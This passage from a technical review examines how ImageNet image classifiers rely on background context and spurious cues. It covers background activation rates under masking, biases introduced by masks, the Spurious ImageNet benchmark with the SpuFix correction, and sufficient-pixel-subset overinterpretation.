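| Top left | 4 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| Top right | 0 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Average | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Applying the weights to the averaged features gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 for basketball and 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1 for orange, the same as averaging each column of scores. The network therefore labels the photograph "basketball", which is correct. But in the top left cell, the only one with the ball, orange scores higher than basketball, 12 to 8. The three cells labelled "basketball" show only the floor. If the features in the top left cell dropped to zero, basketball would still have the higher overall score, 2 to −2.

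The label for the whole picture hides this, but the maps show it without any extra training. Because each cell in a map draws on a wide patch of the photograph, a map can't prove that the floor alone produced a score. Proving that requires removing the object.

### How Karjauv counts background responses

Karjauv projects the ImageNet boxes onto the grid, treats every cell that touches a box as foreground and the rest as background, and notes which class has the highest score in each cell. The background activation rate of a class is the share of its photographs in which at least one background cell gets the class's label. Karjauv calculates it once for the intact photographs and once with a solid mask over everything inside the boxes. These are the averages over all classes:

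| Network | Type | Intact | Object hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | CNN | 55.3% | 24.6% |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 34.5% | 28.7% |
| ConvNeXt | CNN | 55.2% | 34.7% |
| Swin | transformer | 89.2% | 35.8% |
| MaxViT | mixture of both | 90.3% | 37.9% |

The rates for intact photographs are a poor measure of context, so the second column is more useful. In a transformer, the patches exchange information, so a cell over the grass can carry evidence from the dog standing there. This explains why the two rates near 90% fall so steeply when the mask covers the object. Background cells in a CNN get less of this evidence, but they still get some from nearby parts of the object.

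Even that column doesn't measure background-only accuracy, because a photograph counts if a single background cell gets the right label. If a network gave some label to 3% of all cells, whatever they showed, and the cells were independent, the label would appear at least once in 46% of photographs with 20 background cells. A class can therefore have a substantial rate even if the network never gives its label to a whole picture. Ignoring cells with uncertain labels helps only a little. In one of Karjauv's attempts, this lowered the rate for ConvNeXt on intact photographs from 55.2% to 45.4%, but it also lowered the share of object cells with the right label from 58.3% to 54.1%.

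### Classes near 100%

For a few classes, the rate stayed close to 100% with the object hidden. Karjauv lists these examples:

| Class | Rate with the object hidden |
|---|---|
| Web site | 100% in all five networks |
| Yellow lady's slipper | 100% in ConvNeXt and MaxViT |
| Basketball | 98% in MaxViT, 96% in Swin and in a plain vision transformer |
| Bearskin | 98% in MaxViT, 96% in Swin |
| Volleyball | 96% in the plain vision transformer |

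Karjauv describes these rates as near 100% "across all architectures", but the list supports that only for web site. It has no CNN for basketball, bearskin or volleyball. The stronger evidence on those classes in a CNN comes from *Corner Cases*, where all three are at the context end. (A later section compares such lists.)

Based on the pictures, Karjauv suggests that the players and the court trigger "basketball" and that military uniforms trigger "bearskin". These all count as background by the definition used here, so both classes would be clear examples of classification from context without the object, provided that the boxes covered every ball and hat. If a picture showed a parade of thirty guards and only a few had boxes, the other hats would still be visible.

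The web site class is harder to interpret, because most of its photographs show a screen, and the page is the object. If the box covers the main part of a page but not its menu or margin, the "background" is more of the same page. If the box covers the whole photograph, there are no background cells to count. The 100% may therefore come only from photographs where the box left part of the page exposed, and Karjauv doesn't say how many there were.

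It would also help to know how often masked photographs of other classes are labelled "web site". A solid rectangle surrounded by fragments of picture looks a little like a page layout, so this could be a default label for masked pictures. The mask can't be the whole explanation, since the rate was also 100% without it.

Yellow lady's slippers raise a similar question because the flowers can grow in clumps, and a box around the most prominent one leaves its neighbours visible. The plant's leaves and stem may also be outside the box. In ConvNeXt, the rate was 90.2% with the flower visible and 100% with it hidden, which fits 37 and 41 out of 41 photographs. It would be surprising if the network responded only to woodland, because many plants and mushrooms grow there. Leftover flowers are a simpler explanation, and looking through the 41 photographs would test it. *Corner Cases* also places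 this class among those that depend most on context, but it used the same boxes, so a flower without a box would have affected both results.

### When hiding the object increases the response

Hiding an object takes evidence for its class away, so the background activation rate should fall. In some classes it rose instead, mainly in CNNs. Karjauv lists the twenty largest increases in ResNet-50, and eight of them are shown here:

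| Class | Intact | Object hidden | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacamar (a tropical bird) | 33.3% | 71.8% | +38.5 |
| Garden spider | 33.3% | 66.7% | +33.3 |
| Sea slug | 57.6% | 87.9% | +30.3 |
| Earthstar (a fungus) | 13.2% | 42.1% | +28.9 |
| Damselfly | 29.7% | 56.8% | +27.0 |
| European fire salamander | 6.7% | 33.3% | +26.7 |
| Soup bowl | 0.0% | 20.0% | +20.0 |
| Bee eater (a bird) | 39.1% | 58.7% | +19.6 |

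The two rates for jacamar can't both come from 50 photographs. They match 13 and 28 out of 39, so Karjauv probably left out the photographs in which the boxes touch every cell. At least 15 of the 39 must have gained a "jacamar" cell when the mask covered the bird. Chance is an unlikely explanation if no photograph lost one, even for the most extreme of 1,000 classes. The case against chance is weaker if several did, and the two totals don't show how many did.

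Karjauv's first suggestion is that the network has learned to recognize some classes by their habitat as well, but this doesn't show while the object is visible. For example, it may associate a certain kind of foliage with jacamars, but the stronger signal from a visible bird suppresses the response to the leaves. These classes would then depend on context more than they appear to in intact photographs.

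The mask could equally be responsible. Each cell is labeled with its highest-scoring class, so "jacamar" can become a cell's label without any rise in its own score if the mask lowers the score of the previous top class.

### The garden spider test

The garden spider photograph described at the start was Karjauv's attempt to separate habitat from mask. ResNet-50 labelled the web cells as follows in its four versions:

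| Version | Labels of the web cells |
|---|---|
| Original, with the spider | spider web |
| Mask over the spider | several change to garden spider |
| Spider erased by a generative model | spider web |
| Spider erased, then the same mask added | several change to garden spider |

The last version no longer contained a spider, so the mask itself may have caused the flip. The same flip occurred with masks of other colours. The whole picture was labelled "garden spider" both in the original and with the spider masked, so an experimenter who compared only those two labels would have noticed nothing.

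Karjauv points out that cells next to the mask inevitably register its unnatural edge. It is unclear why the edge would favour "garden spider" in particular. The cause could be an interaction with the web, a quirk of the learned weights, or a disturbance in the layers that rescale the features.

The network may respond to any compact shape in the middle of a web, since nearly all such shapes in its training photographs would be spiders. In that case, the flip would show that context affects the label, but the web and the mask would produce it only together. Placing the same mask on a lawn or a brick wall would test this. If the label were still "garden spider", the web would be irrelevant.

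The test covers one photograph, and Karjauv calls it preliminary, so it doesn't show that a mask caused the increase for jacamars or salamanders. But nobody can take those increases as evidence of hidden dependence on habitat until someone has erased the objects without a mask. The inpainted validation photographs in *Corner Cases* would work for that, but Fatima and colleagues report labels only for whole pictures.

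### What a mask adds to the picture

Bias from masks was a known problem before these studies. When Jain and colleagues blacked out small squares across a photograph, ResNet-50's prediction quickly changed, even if they started with the least relevant squares. By the time a quarter of the picture was black, the new predictions mostly had little to do with the image. ImageNet's bounding boxes cover about half of the picture on average, so hiding an object usually blacks out more than a quarter of it.

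A single block does less damage than scattered squares of the same total area, though. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels until nothing remained, and averaged ResNet-50's accuracy over the whole process. The average was 18% when they chose the squares at random and 34% when they removed the most relevant ones first. Random squares did more harm because they formed a pattern like a maze or a crossword puzzle, while the most relevant squares tended to be next to each other.

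#### Shape and colour

Balasubramanian and Feizi distinguish three effects of a mask: it removes content, adds a colour, and adds a shape. To isolate the effect of the shape, they compared two versions of each photograph. In one, the mask followed the object's outline. In the other, they cut the same mask into quarters and moved each to the opposite corner of the picture. The rearranged mask covers an equally large area in the same colour, but its shape no longer matches the object.

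Breaking the mask also uncovers part of the object, which raises accuracy. The researchers therefore compared this gain across masking methods, including one of their own that keeps the mask's shape and colour out of the calculation. With black and grey masks, the gain was much smaller for sunglasses and obelisks, because ResNet-50 already recognised many of them from the mask's shape. In some classes, such as T-shirt, accuracy was even higher with a complete mask than with a broken one.

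The colour contributed too, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey. An experimenter who hides sunglasses this way will overestimate how much the network relies on faces and beaches. Sunglasses are also one of the fifteen classes in Hard ImageNet, where this leak affects only the test that greyed out the object's own pixels.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) analyzes the same leak mathematically. If a mask's shape depends on the class, accuracy on masked pictures reflects information in the shape as well as in the visible pixels.

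In other classes, a mask makes the surroundings look less useful than they are. Under a black mask, ResNet-50 often called a prairie grouse a black grouse, and it called a bee eater a kite (the bird of prey) or a vulture. Bee eaters are also among the classes whose background response rose in Karjauv's test. The same network can label more background cells "bee eater" and still give the whole masked picture a different label. The masks also differed, since Karjauv covered whole boxes and Balasubramanian and Feizi covered outlines.

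#### Masking inside the network

Balasubramanian and Feizi propose layer masking, which runs the network only on the visible part of the picture. Before each layer, it fills a narrow strip inside the hidden area with averages of the neighbouring values, so that the filters don't respond to a sharp edge. After the layer, it discards every position that depends only on the hidden area. The last step averages only the remaining positions. When random squares were hidden, ResNet-50's average accuracy was 58% with layer masking, compared with 18% when the squares were filled with black and 24% when they were filled with grey.

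Training a network on pictures with grey patches also made it much less sensitive to grey masks. But the network still used the shape of the mask for some classes, including sunglasses and megaliths. This matters for modern CNNs because many training recipes now include such patches. A network trained this way may seem unaffected by masks on average but still be misled by them in particular classes.

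#### Measuring and correcting the bias

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* that the problem extends beyond CNNs and everyday photographs. They trained a vision transformer to find tumours in brain scans. Masking irrelevant parts of a scan left the tumour visible but changed the model's answer from "tumor" to "healthy", which had become a default answer.

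They measure such a bias by how much masking changes the frequency of each answer. With p as a class's share of the answers on intact images and q as its share on masked ones,

bias = sum over classes of q × log(q/p)

If a network answers "healthy" and "tumor" equally often on intact scans, but "healthy" 80% of the time on masked ones, the bias is 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4, or about 0.19. The bias is zero if the frequencies don't change. The measure suits random masks better than masks over the labelled object, because if every dog in ImageNet is hidden, the network should answer "dog" less often, and the frequencies would change even if the removal method were perfect.

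Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias without changing the network, by adding one linear step that converts its scores on a masked image into new ones. They fit this step so that the answer on a masked image matches the answer on the intact one, and in their medical tests it worked about as well as retraining. In an experiment on context, however, if the masks used for fitting covered the object, the step would learn to restore the object's label from what was left, which is the ability the experiment is supposed to measure. With 1,000 classes, the full version would also have about a million adjustable values, and ImageNet has only 50,000 validation photographs to fit them on.

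Inpainting avoids a solid colour, at the risk, described earlier, of drawing part of the object again.

### Hiding the background instead

Hiding everything except the object introduces a similar bias. In the search test on COCO photographs described earlier, Meivar and Avidan averaged the network's features over the object alone. The grey surroundings still affected the result, because those features already contained information from around the object.

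They measured how similar each description was to the average object of its own class and to the average object on a plain background, on a scale where 1 means identical. For searches that failed only once the context was removed, descriptions from DINOv2, a vision transformer, had a similarity of 0.65 to the object's own class and 0.40 to plain-background objects when the image was intact. With the object on grey, the similarities were 0.29 and 0.31, so the lead of the object's own class fell from 0.25 to slightly below zero.

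The wrong matches were often bizarre. A bench matched an aeroplane, a frisbee a cake, and a toaster a remote control. A third of the failures matched "kite" (the toy), which usually appears against an empty sky, so kite is something like a default answer for objects on grey. A class-by-class test of object-only accuracy would probably rate kites as very robust, partly because of the grey background. Conversely, a class that seldom appears on plain backgrounds may look dependent on its context because the grey resembles the surroundings of another class.

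When Meivar and Avidan pasted the objects into random real scenes instead of onto grey, eight of the ten networks did at least as badly, so the grey background isn't the only cause of the failures. With blurred surroundings, the two strongest networks trained without labels kept 9 to 12 points more of their full-image accuracy. Shuffling the background pixels instead, which preserves the colours but not the layout, removed this gain, so the blurred scenes evidently still provided some useful context.

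ConvNeXt-L, the only CNN in the main comparison, correctly matched 68.2% of objects in full images and 45.0% on a grey background. A simple classifier trained on its features scored 80.0% and 49.7%. These losses seem to contradict the results of Karjauv, who also hid the background. In that test, the share of object cells with the right label fell only from 33.7% to 33.5% in ResNet-50 and from 58.3% to 57.0% in ConvNeXt.

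Object size probably accounts for much of the difference. ImageNet's objects are mostly large, and in COCO, ConvNeXt-L kept 92% of its accuracy for the largest third of objects and 24% for the smallest third. Karjauv also kept everything inside each object's box, including some background, while Meivar and Avidan cut along the outline. These figures are averages over many classes, and neither study reports how much accuracy each class keeps when only the object remains.

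## Photographs that contain the cue but not the object

Masks and inpainting both alter the photograph, so the network may be responding partly to the alteration. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues avoided this in *Spurious Features Everywhere* by looking for real photographs that show something typical of a class but not the object itself, such as a bird feeder with no hummingbird. If a classifier labels that photograph "hummingbird", the scene was enough to produce the label without the bird.

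They call a spurious feature harmful if it can trigger the class by itself, which can happen in two ways. First, networks can apply the label to pictures that belong to no ImageNet class, as they do when they label a feeder "hummingbird", and ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. Second, the feature can appear in two classes. Water jets appear in both fireboat and fountain photographs, but more of the fireboat training photographs show one, and networks label many fountains "fireboat". A feeder can also override another class, as when four networks labeled photographs of bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although bee is one of the 1,000 labels.

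### Finding the cues

Like Singla and Feizi, Neuhaus and colleagues started with an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For each training photograph in a class, they calculated the 2,048 products of feature and weight that add up to the class's score, then subtracted the class average. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these products varied most. Each direction, or component, is a combination of the 2,048 products. One component might be strong in hummingbird photographs with a feeder and weak in the others.

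The components split the score exactly:

class score = average score of the class's training photographs + contribution of each component

A component's contribution is the photograph's position along the component's direction, multiplied by the sum of the direction's entries. For example, with only two products, a photograph that exceeds the class average by 2 on the first and 4 on the second scores 6 above average. Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), its position is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4, so the contribution is 4.4 × 1.4 = 6.16. Along the other direction, (0.8, −0.6), its position is −0.8, so the contribution is −0.8 × 0.2 = −0.16. The two contributions add up to 6.

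To see what a component responds to, the researchers took a plain grey image and changed its pixels, within a limit, to make the component's contribution as large as possible. This would produce meaningless noise in an ordinary network, but it produces recognisable shapes in an adversarially trained one. They made such pictures for the 128 components that varied most in each class, and kept the ten pictures to which the network gave the highest probability for that class. One of the pictures made for hummingbirds showed a feeder and no bird.

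A machine learning researcher then looked at each of the ten, together with the five training photographs in which it contributed most and heat maps of where it responded. A component counted as spurious if it met three conditions:

- the generated picture mainly showed something other than the class
- the five photographs consistently showed the same thing
- the heat maps lay mostly off the object

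This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet, and produced 337 components. A second person checked them and kept 322, in 233 classes. Since the second person checked only these 337 components, the list is more likely to miss cues than to include doubtful ones.

The method found cues that *Salient ImageNet* had missed, including those for hummingbird, koala and freight car. The five features per class in that study often respond to much the same thing. For badgers, three of the five were strongest in exactly the same photographs. Principal components must point in different directions, so they are more likely to pick out a cue that only some of the photographs share. A feeder is visible in only 15% of the hummingbird training photographs and partly visible in another 15%. A cue can therefore be strong enough to trigger a class even if most of the class's photographs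 don't contain it.

### Collecting the photographs

Neuhaus and colleagues chose 100 classes with one cue each and searched OpenImages, a collection of about 9 million photographs. They ranked the photographs by how much the cue's component contributed to the class score. To be included, a photograph had to get the class's label from at least two of four networks (the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and three ordinary CNNs). Two people also had to agree that it showed the cue but not the object. The result, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 photographs for each class. Some of the pairs are:

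| Class | Cue |
|---|---|
| Hummingbird | bird feeder, red flowers |
| Koala | eucalyptus and other plants |
| Freight car | graffiti |
| Fireboat | water jet |
| Flagpole | US flag |
| Gondola | houses by the water |
| Bookshop | shop front |
| Quill | handwritten text |

The photographs are unedited, but they are not a random sample. At least two networks had already misclassified each one, so the set can't show how often a typical photograph of a feeder gets the label "hummingbird".

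The collection probably captures more than the quirks of the four networks used to choose it. ResNet-101, which wasn't among them, did worse on the finished collection than any of the three ordinary CNNs that were.

### Scoring a class

A network that doesn't rely on the cue should give a photograph of a feeder a much lower probability of "hummingbird" than a photograph of a real hummingbird. Neuhaus and colleagues measure this with the AUC (area under the curve). They pair every cue photograph with each of the class's 50 ImageNet validation photographs, and the AUC is the share of pairs in which the validation photograph gets the higher probability, with ties counting as half. A perfect score is 1, and chance is 0.5.

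In this invented example, a network gives three hummingbirds probabilities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40, and three empty feeders 0.85, 0.30 and 0.10:

| | Feeder, 0.85 | Feeder, 0.30 | Feeder, 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird, 0.95 | bird higher | bird higher | bird higher |
| Hummingbird, 0.80 | feeder higher | bird higher | bird higher |
| Hummingbird, 0.40 | feeder higher | bird higher | bird higher |

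The bird wins seven of the nine comparisons, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78.

AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities. If the birds had scored 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 and the feeders 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, the AUC would be a perfect 1, but the network would label all six photographs "hummingbird". Similarly, a ConvNeXt-L pretrained on a larger dataset had an AUC of 0.93 for quills, yet it labelled more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting "quill".

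The AUC also depends on how well the network recognises the real objects. A network that gives many real hummingbirds a low probability will have a lower AUC even if feeders have little effect on it. The two sets of photographs also come from different collections, so a network may distinguish them partly by differences unrelated to the object.

### From flagpoles to pucks

With 75 photographs of one kind and 50 of the other, an AUC near 0.8 has a standard error of roughly 0.04, and classes often differ by much more than that. In the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the average AUC over the 100 classes was 0.630, but it was 0.332 for bookshop, 0.279 for flagpole and 0.246 for Band Aid. Values below 0.5 mean that photographs without the object usually got a higher probability than photographs with it. This network can assign a higher "flagpole" probability to a flag that fills the picture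 than to a real flagpole, particularly because the researchers had searched 9 million photographs for the strongest examples of the cue.

The AUC also varied widely between classes in stronger networks. Even after pretraining on a larger dataset, it could be as low as 0.5 for classes such as bakery, flagpole, wing and pole.

For hockey pucks, Neuhaus and colleagues report an AUC of 0.69, and the network labels every photograph in the collection "puck" although none shows one. They conclude that the network never learned to recognise the puck, because it is tiny or invisible in many training photographs. That is plausible, but the test can't establish it, since a network might respond to both the rink and the puck. The AUC would be above 0.5 if the puck added a little to the score, or if the ImageNet photographs were more typical hockey scenes.

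### More data and more labels

Neuhaus and colleagues tested dozens of existing networks, some trained only on the usual 1,000-class ImageNet and others first trained on more data. ImageNet-21k, a larger version with about 21,000 classes, allows the cleanest comparison because several architectures are available in three forms. These are the mean AUCs over the 100 classes:

| Architecture | Trained only on 1,000 classes | Pretrained on ImageNet-21k, then fine-tuned on 1,000 classes | ImageNet-21k, before fine-tuning |
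|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.802 | 0.892 | 0.939 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |

The first three are CNNs and the last is a vision transformer. Neuhaus and colleagues found no clear advantage for either type.

Pretraining helped in all four, and fine-tuning then lost part of the gain. Not every network followed this pattern. A small DeiT scored 0.851 without the larger dataset and 0.845 with it. Swin-B's score rose from 0.808 to 0.877 during fine-tuning, although the paper lists the Swin networks among those that got worse.

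The extra labels may matter more than the extra photographs. Flag, bird feeder and eucalyptus are classes of their own in ImageNet-21k, so training on it penalizes a network for confusing a flag with a flagpole. A ResNet-50 also trained on a billion Instagram photographs scored 0.850, about the same as one trained only on the 1,000 classes (0.851), though their training differed in other ways too.

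The extra labels also make the test easier. A network with a label for "flag" can assign most of its probability to that label, which lowers the probability of "flagpole". With only the 1,000 usual labels, often none is correct for a photograph of a flag, and "flagpole" may be the closest. This explains some of the false alarms, but these errors still matter because a classifier in use will be given many pictures that fit none of its labels.

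### Is the training set to blame?

These results are the basis for the earlier conclusion that spurious features come mainly from the training set. Every network trained only on the 1,000 classes had a mean AUC well below 1, whatever its architecture.

The mean AUCs of these networks ranged from 0.630 for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 to 0.882 for VOLO-D5, a transformer, although they had all learned from the same photographs. Accuracy explains part of this range, since the first network gets only 57.4% of ordinary ImageNet photographs right and the second 87.1%. But it can't explain all of it, because ResNet-101 is slightly more accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50 (82.8% against 81.2%) and yet its mean AUC is about 0.10 lower.

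The adversarially trained network was also at a disadvantage because the researchers had used its components to rank the photographs. This probably made little difference, since a second adversarially trained ResNet-50, which Singla and Feizi had used, did almost as badly, with 0.651.

So the training photographs determine which cues a network can learn, but how much it relies on those cues also depends on how it is trained. The gap between adversarial and ordinary training in a ResNet-50 is 0.22, twice the largest gain in the table from ImageNet-21k pretraining, measured after fine-tuning (0.11).

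A later experiment supports the claim about the training set more directly. CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing it with the names of the classes, without training on ImageNet labels. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with simple classifiers trained on CLIP's representations of ImageNet photographs, in a test that included 50 of the cues from Spurious ImageNet. Using the class names separated real objects from misleading cues better than the trained classifiers. Both methods used the same image-processing part, so the trained classifiers' additional dependence on the cues must come from the way the labels were attached to it. More detailed class descriptions made no measurable difference to the results on the cues, though they helped with ambiguous names such as "crane".

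### Subtracting the cue

Because each component's contribution to a score is known, Neuhaus and colleagues could remove a cue without retraining the network. Their correction, SpuFix, subtracts the contributions of a class's spurious components whenever they are positive:

corrected score = score − sum of positive contributions from spurious components

If a photograph scores 12 for "hummingbird" and the feeder component contributes 5 of that, the corrected score is 7, so another class with a score of 9 now ranks higher. If the component contributes −2, the score stays at 12.

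Other networks have different features, so the components don't carry over directly. For each cue, SpuFix finds the direction in the new network whose values correlate most closely with those of the original component across the class's training photographs. This requires no new labels.

| Network | Mean AUC before | Mean AUC after | ImageNet accuracy before | ImageNet accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
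| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.851 | 0.860 | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 0.910 | 0.913 | 87.0% | 87.0% |

The correction worked far better in the network where the researchers had found the cues. The AUC rose in 95 of the 100 classes in that network, including from 0.279 to 0.819 for flagpole and from 0.332 to 0.932 for bookshop. Most other networks improved by 0.03 or less. In those networks, the matched direction may capture only part of the cue, or the network may also use cues that aren't on the list.

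The large improvement in the first network is also partly built in, since SpuFix subtracts the same quantity that the researchers used to choose the photographs. They therefore collected 30 more photographs without consulting any network:

| Cue without the object | Wrongly given the class's label | After SpuFix |
|---|---|---|
| Bird feeder (hummingbird) | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Buildings by a canal (gondola) | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
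| US flag (flagpole) | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

These samples are small and cover only the adversarially trained network, but they show that both the false alarms and the improvement occur outside the filtered collection.

The same network lost 0.6 points of ordinary accuracy, which Neuhaus and colleagues consider partly a good sign. Several of the new errors are in classes such as balance beam and puck, where the standard crop often cuts the object out of the image. Whether losing those correct answers is an improvement depends on what the classifier is for. Fatima and colleagues add that less is known about how well such corrections work when objects change in size or position.

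### Later work with the same cues

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) tested a more targeted correction on a vision transformer, using seven ImageNet classes with known cues. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the transformer's internal numbers into a longer list of features, few of which are active at once. In a photograph of a freight car, the features that contributed most to the class included graffiti, containers and wheels. Switching off one cue feature per class, each identified from a single photograph, raised the mean AUC from 0.854 to 0.904 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. SpuFix, which uses all of a class's training photographs, reached a mean AUC of 0.917.

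*Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* (2024) used a generative model to make new pictures for six classes, each meant to show the cue without the object. In every class except flagpole, these pictures misled four classifiers more often than the real photographs in Spurious ImageNet did. However, the generative model may draw part of the object, which is also a risk with inpainting.

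*DASH* (2025) extends the search to vision-language models. It looks through billions of web images for groups of similar pictures in which a model reports an object that an object detector doesn't find. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) still uses an older cue, the water jet, as a known shortcut for telling fireboats from lifeboats.

### A false alarm is not a failure to recognise

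A low AUC shows that the cue is enough, or nearly enough, to trigger the label, but not that the network requires the cue. Classes A and C in the earlier table of invented classes would both produce false alarms. Hummingbirds are probably closer to A, at least for feeders, because about 70% of their training photographs show no feeder.

Testing whether a model needs the cue to recognise the object requires photographs of the object without the cue. Hosseini and colleagues ran such a test on the same 100 classes, but with vision-language models. Llama 3.2 recognised American alligators 24.7 points more often in photographs with the most lily pads than in those with the fewest. For indigo buntings, whose cue in the ImageNet classifiers is twigs, the largest gap was 6.7 points, for branches. That is less than the average gap of 8.5 points that random orderings produced for this model in the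 fifteen Hard ImageNet classes. There is therefore no clear evidence that Llama 3.2 needs branches to recognise a bunting, but nobody has reported the same kind of test for the ImageNet classifiers in which twigs cause the false alarms.

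## Recognition from a few per cent of the pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found that CNNs also give confident labels to a few scattered pixels in which people can make out almost nothing. They call this overinterpretation. It differs from a bird feeder triggering the label "hummingbird", because a person can at least see and name the feeder. Their experiments remove far more of the picture than any described so far, and they use the network's confidence to choose what to remove.

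### The search

The method comes from Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*. A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of pixels that alone keeps the network's confidence in a class at or above a chosen threshold. All other pixels take the average colour of the dataset, a shade of grey. There are far too many possible sets to test, so the search takes a shortcut in two stages:

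1. Mask the pixel whose removal leaves confidence highest, and repeat until the whole picture is grey.
2. Restore the pixels in reverse order until confidence reaches the threshold.

Take an invented picture with four pixels, A to D. The network's confidence in the full picture is 0.97, and the threshold is 0.90.

| Pixels left | Confidence if one more is masked | Pixel masked |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | A: 0.35, B: 0.86, C: 0.70, D: 0.88 | D |
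| A, B, C | A: 0.30, B: 0.92, C: 0.65 | B |
| A, C | A: 0.45, C: 0.60 | C |
| A | A: 0.10 | A |

In the second stage, restoring A alone brings confidence to 0.60, and adding C brings it to 0.92. C alone gives 0.45, so both are needed, and the subset is A and C.

Confidence fell to 0.88 after the first step and then rose to 0.92, which can happen if B looks like evidence for another class once D is gone. A search that stopped at the first value below 0.90 would have kept all four pixels, so the first stage always runs to the end. This stage can still miss a smaller subset, since it never tested D alone, for example.

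To find further subsets, the experimenter masks A and C and repeats the search on B and D. A photograph with one sufficient subset on the object and another in the background would be like class A in the earlier table of invented classes, where either source is enough. Carter and colleagues kept only the first subset from each CIFAR-10 photograph, so they can't say how often this happens. If the grey picture alone reaches the threshold, the class is a default answer and the method returns no subset.

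#### Large pictures

For an image of n pixels, the first stage runs the network n(n + 1)/2 times. That is 10 runs for four pixels, about 525,000 for a 32 by 32 image, and about 4 billion for the 299 by 299 input of Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet.

For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues therefore used gradients. A single calculation estimates how confidence would change if each pixel began to fade to grey. They masked the 100 pixels with the smallest estimated loss of confidence, recalculated, and repeated this until every pixel was masked, which takes about 900 rounds. The estimates are accurate only for tiny changes, but masking replaces a pixel completely, so the order is less reliable. The researchers ran the network on the final subset to confirm that it reached the threshold, but the subset may include unnecessary pixels.

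### Fifty-one pixels out of 1,024

CIFAR-10 contains photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and ship. With a confidence threshold of 99%, the average subset for three CNNs covered 2.2% to 2.5% of the picture, or 22 to 26 pixels. These averages include only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence from the whole picture, which made up 78% to 90% of the test set.

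Networks tend to be overconfident, so Carter and colleagues also rescaled the networks' confidence to match how often they are right. The average subset of pixels for ResNet18 then grew from 2.5% to 3.5% of the picture. For VGG16 it grew from 2.2% to 8.3%, but only 23 photographs still reached the threshold.

They then reduced every photograph to 5% of its pixels, keeping the 51 or so that the search would mask last. They tested the original networks on these pictures and also trained new networks on them.

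| Network | Original, full photographs | Original, chosen 5% | Original, random 5% | New, chosen 5% | New, random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

The original networks did as well on the chosen pixels as on full photographs, and their confidence was slightly higher on average. The search makes this likely, since it keeps pixels that support the predicted class and discards those that count against it. The networks did no better than guessing on random pixels.

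#### People on the same pixels

Four people classified 100 test photographs, ten per class, that the networks had labelled correctly with at least 99% confidence. They got 19.2% right when shown 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30%, and 68.2% with 50%. People get about 94% right on full CIFAR-10 photographs.

The comparison favours the networks, because the search chose the pixels to suit them. Nobody searched for the 51 pixels that would help a person most. Like the volunteers whom Zhu and colleagues tested on backgrounds alone, the participants also had no practice. Practice helped the networks, whose accuracy on random pixels rose from 10% to at least 50% after training on such pictures. The human scores show that people without practice recognise little in the chosen pixels, but a trained person might still be able to classify images from them.

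### Which classes need the fewest pixels

Carter and colleagues give exact subset sizes for single classes only in ImageNet, for the classes at the two ends of the list. With Inception v3 and a threshold of 90%, the average subset covered 9.1% of the picture.

| Smallest subsets | Share of picture | Largest subsets | Share of picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearskin | 1.1% | English foxhound | 40.0% |
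| Bath towel | 1.3% | Bee eater | 28.4% |
| Wallet | 1.4% | Trolleybus | 27.7% |
| Fire screen | 1.7% | Japanese spaniel | 27.3% |
| Coffeepot | 1.9% | Whippet | 27.0% |

These sizes come from the 23,080 validation photographs that the network classified with at least 90% confidence, an average of 23 per class, with fewer for classes it seldom predicts that confidently. The English foxhound looks much like ImageNet's other hounds, so its 40% may be based on only a few photographs.

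The grey fill may also affect the ranking. If the network already has some confidence that a mostly grey picture is a bath towel or a wallet, a few pixels will be enough to reach 90%. The fill could have the opposite effect on bee eaters, which ResNet-50 often misclassified as other birds under a black mask. Recording the network's confidence in each class for a plain grey picture would show how much the fill favours some classes.

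Subset size also doesn't measure dependence on context. In the 299 by 299 picture, 1.1% is about 1,000 pixels, which could lie on the bearskin or on the guard's uniform. Comparing the subsets with ImageNet's bounding boxes would give the share of pixels on the object for each class.

### Are the important pixels at the border?

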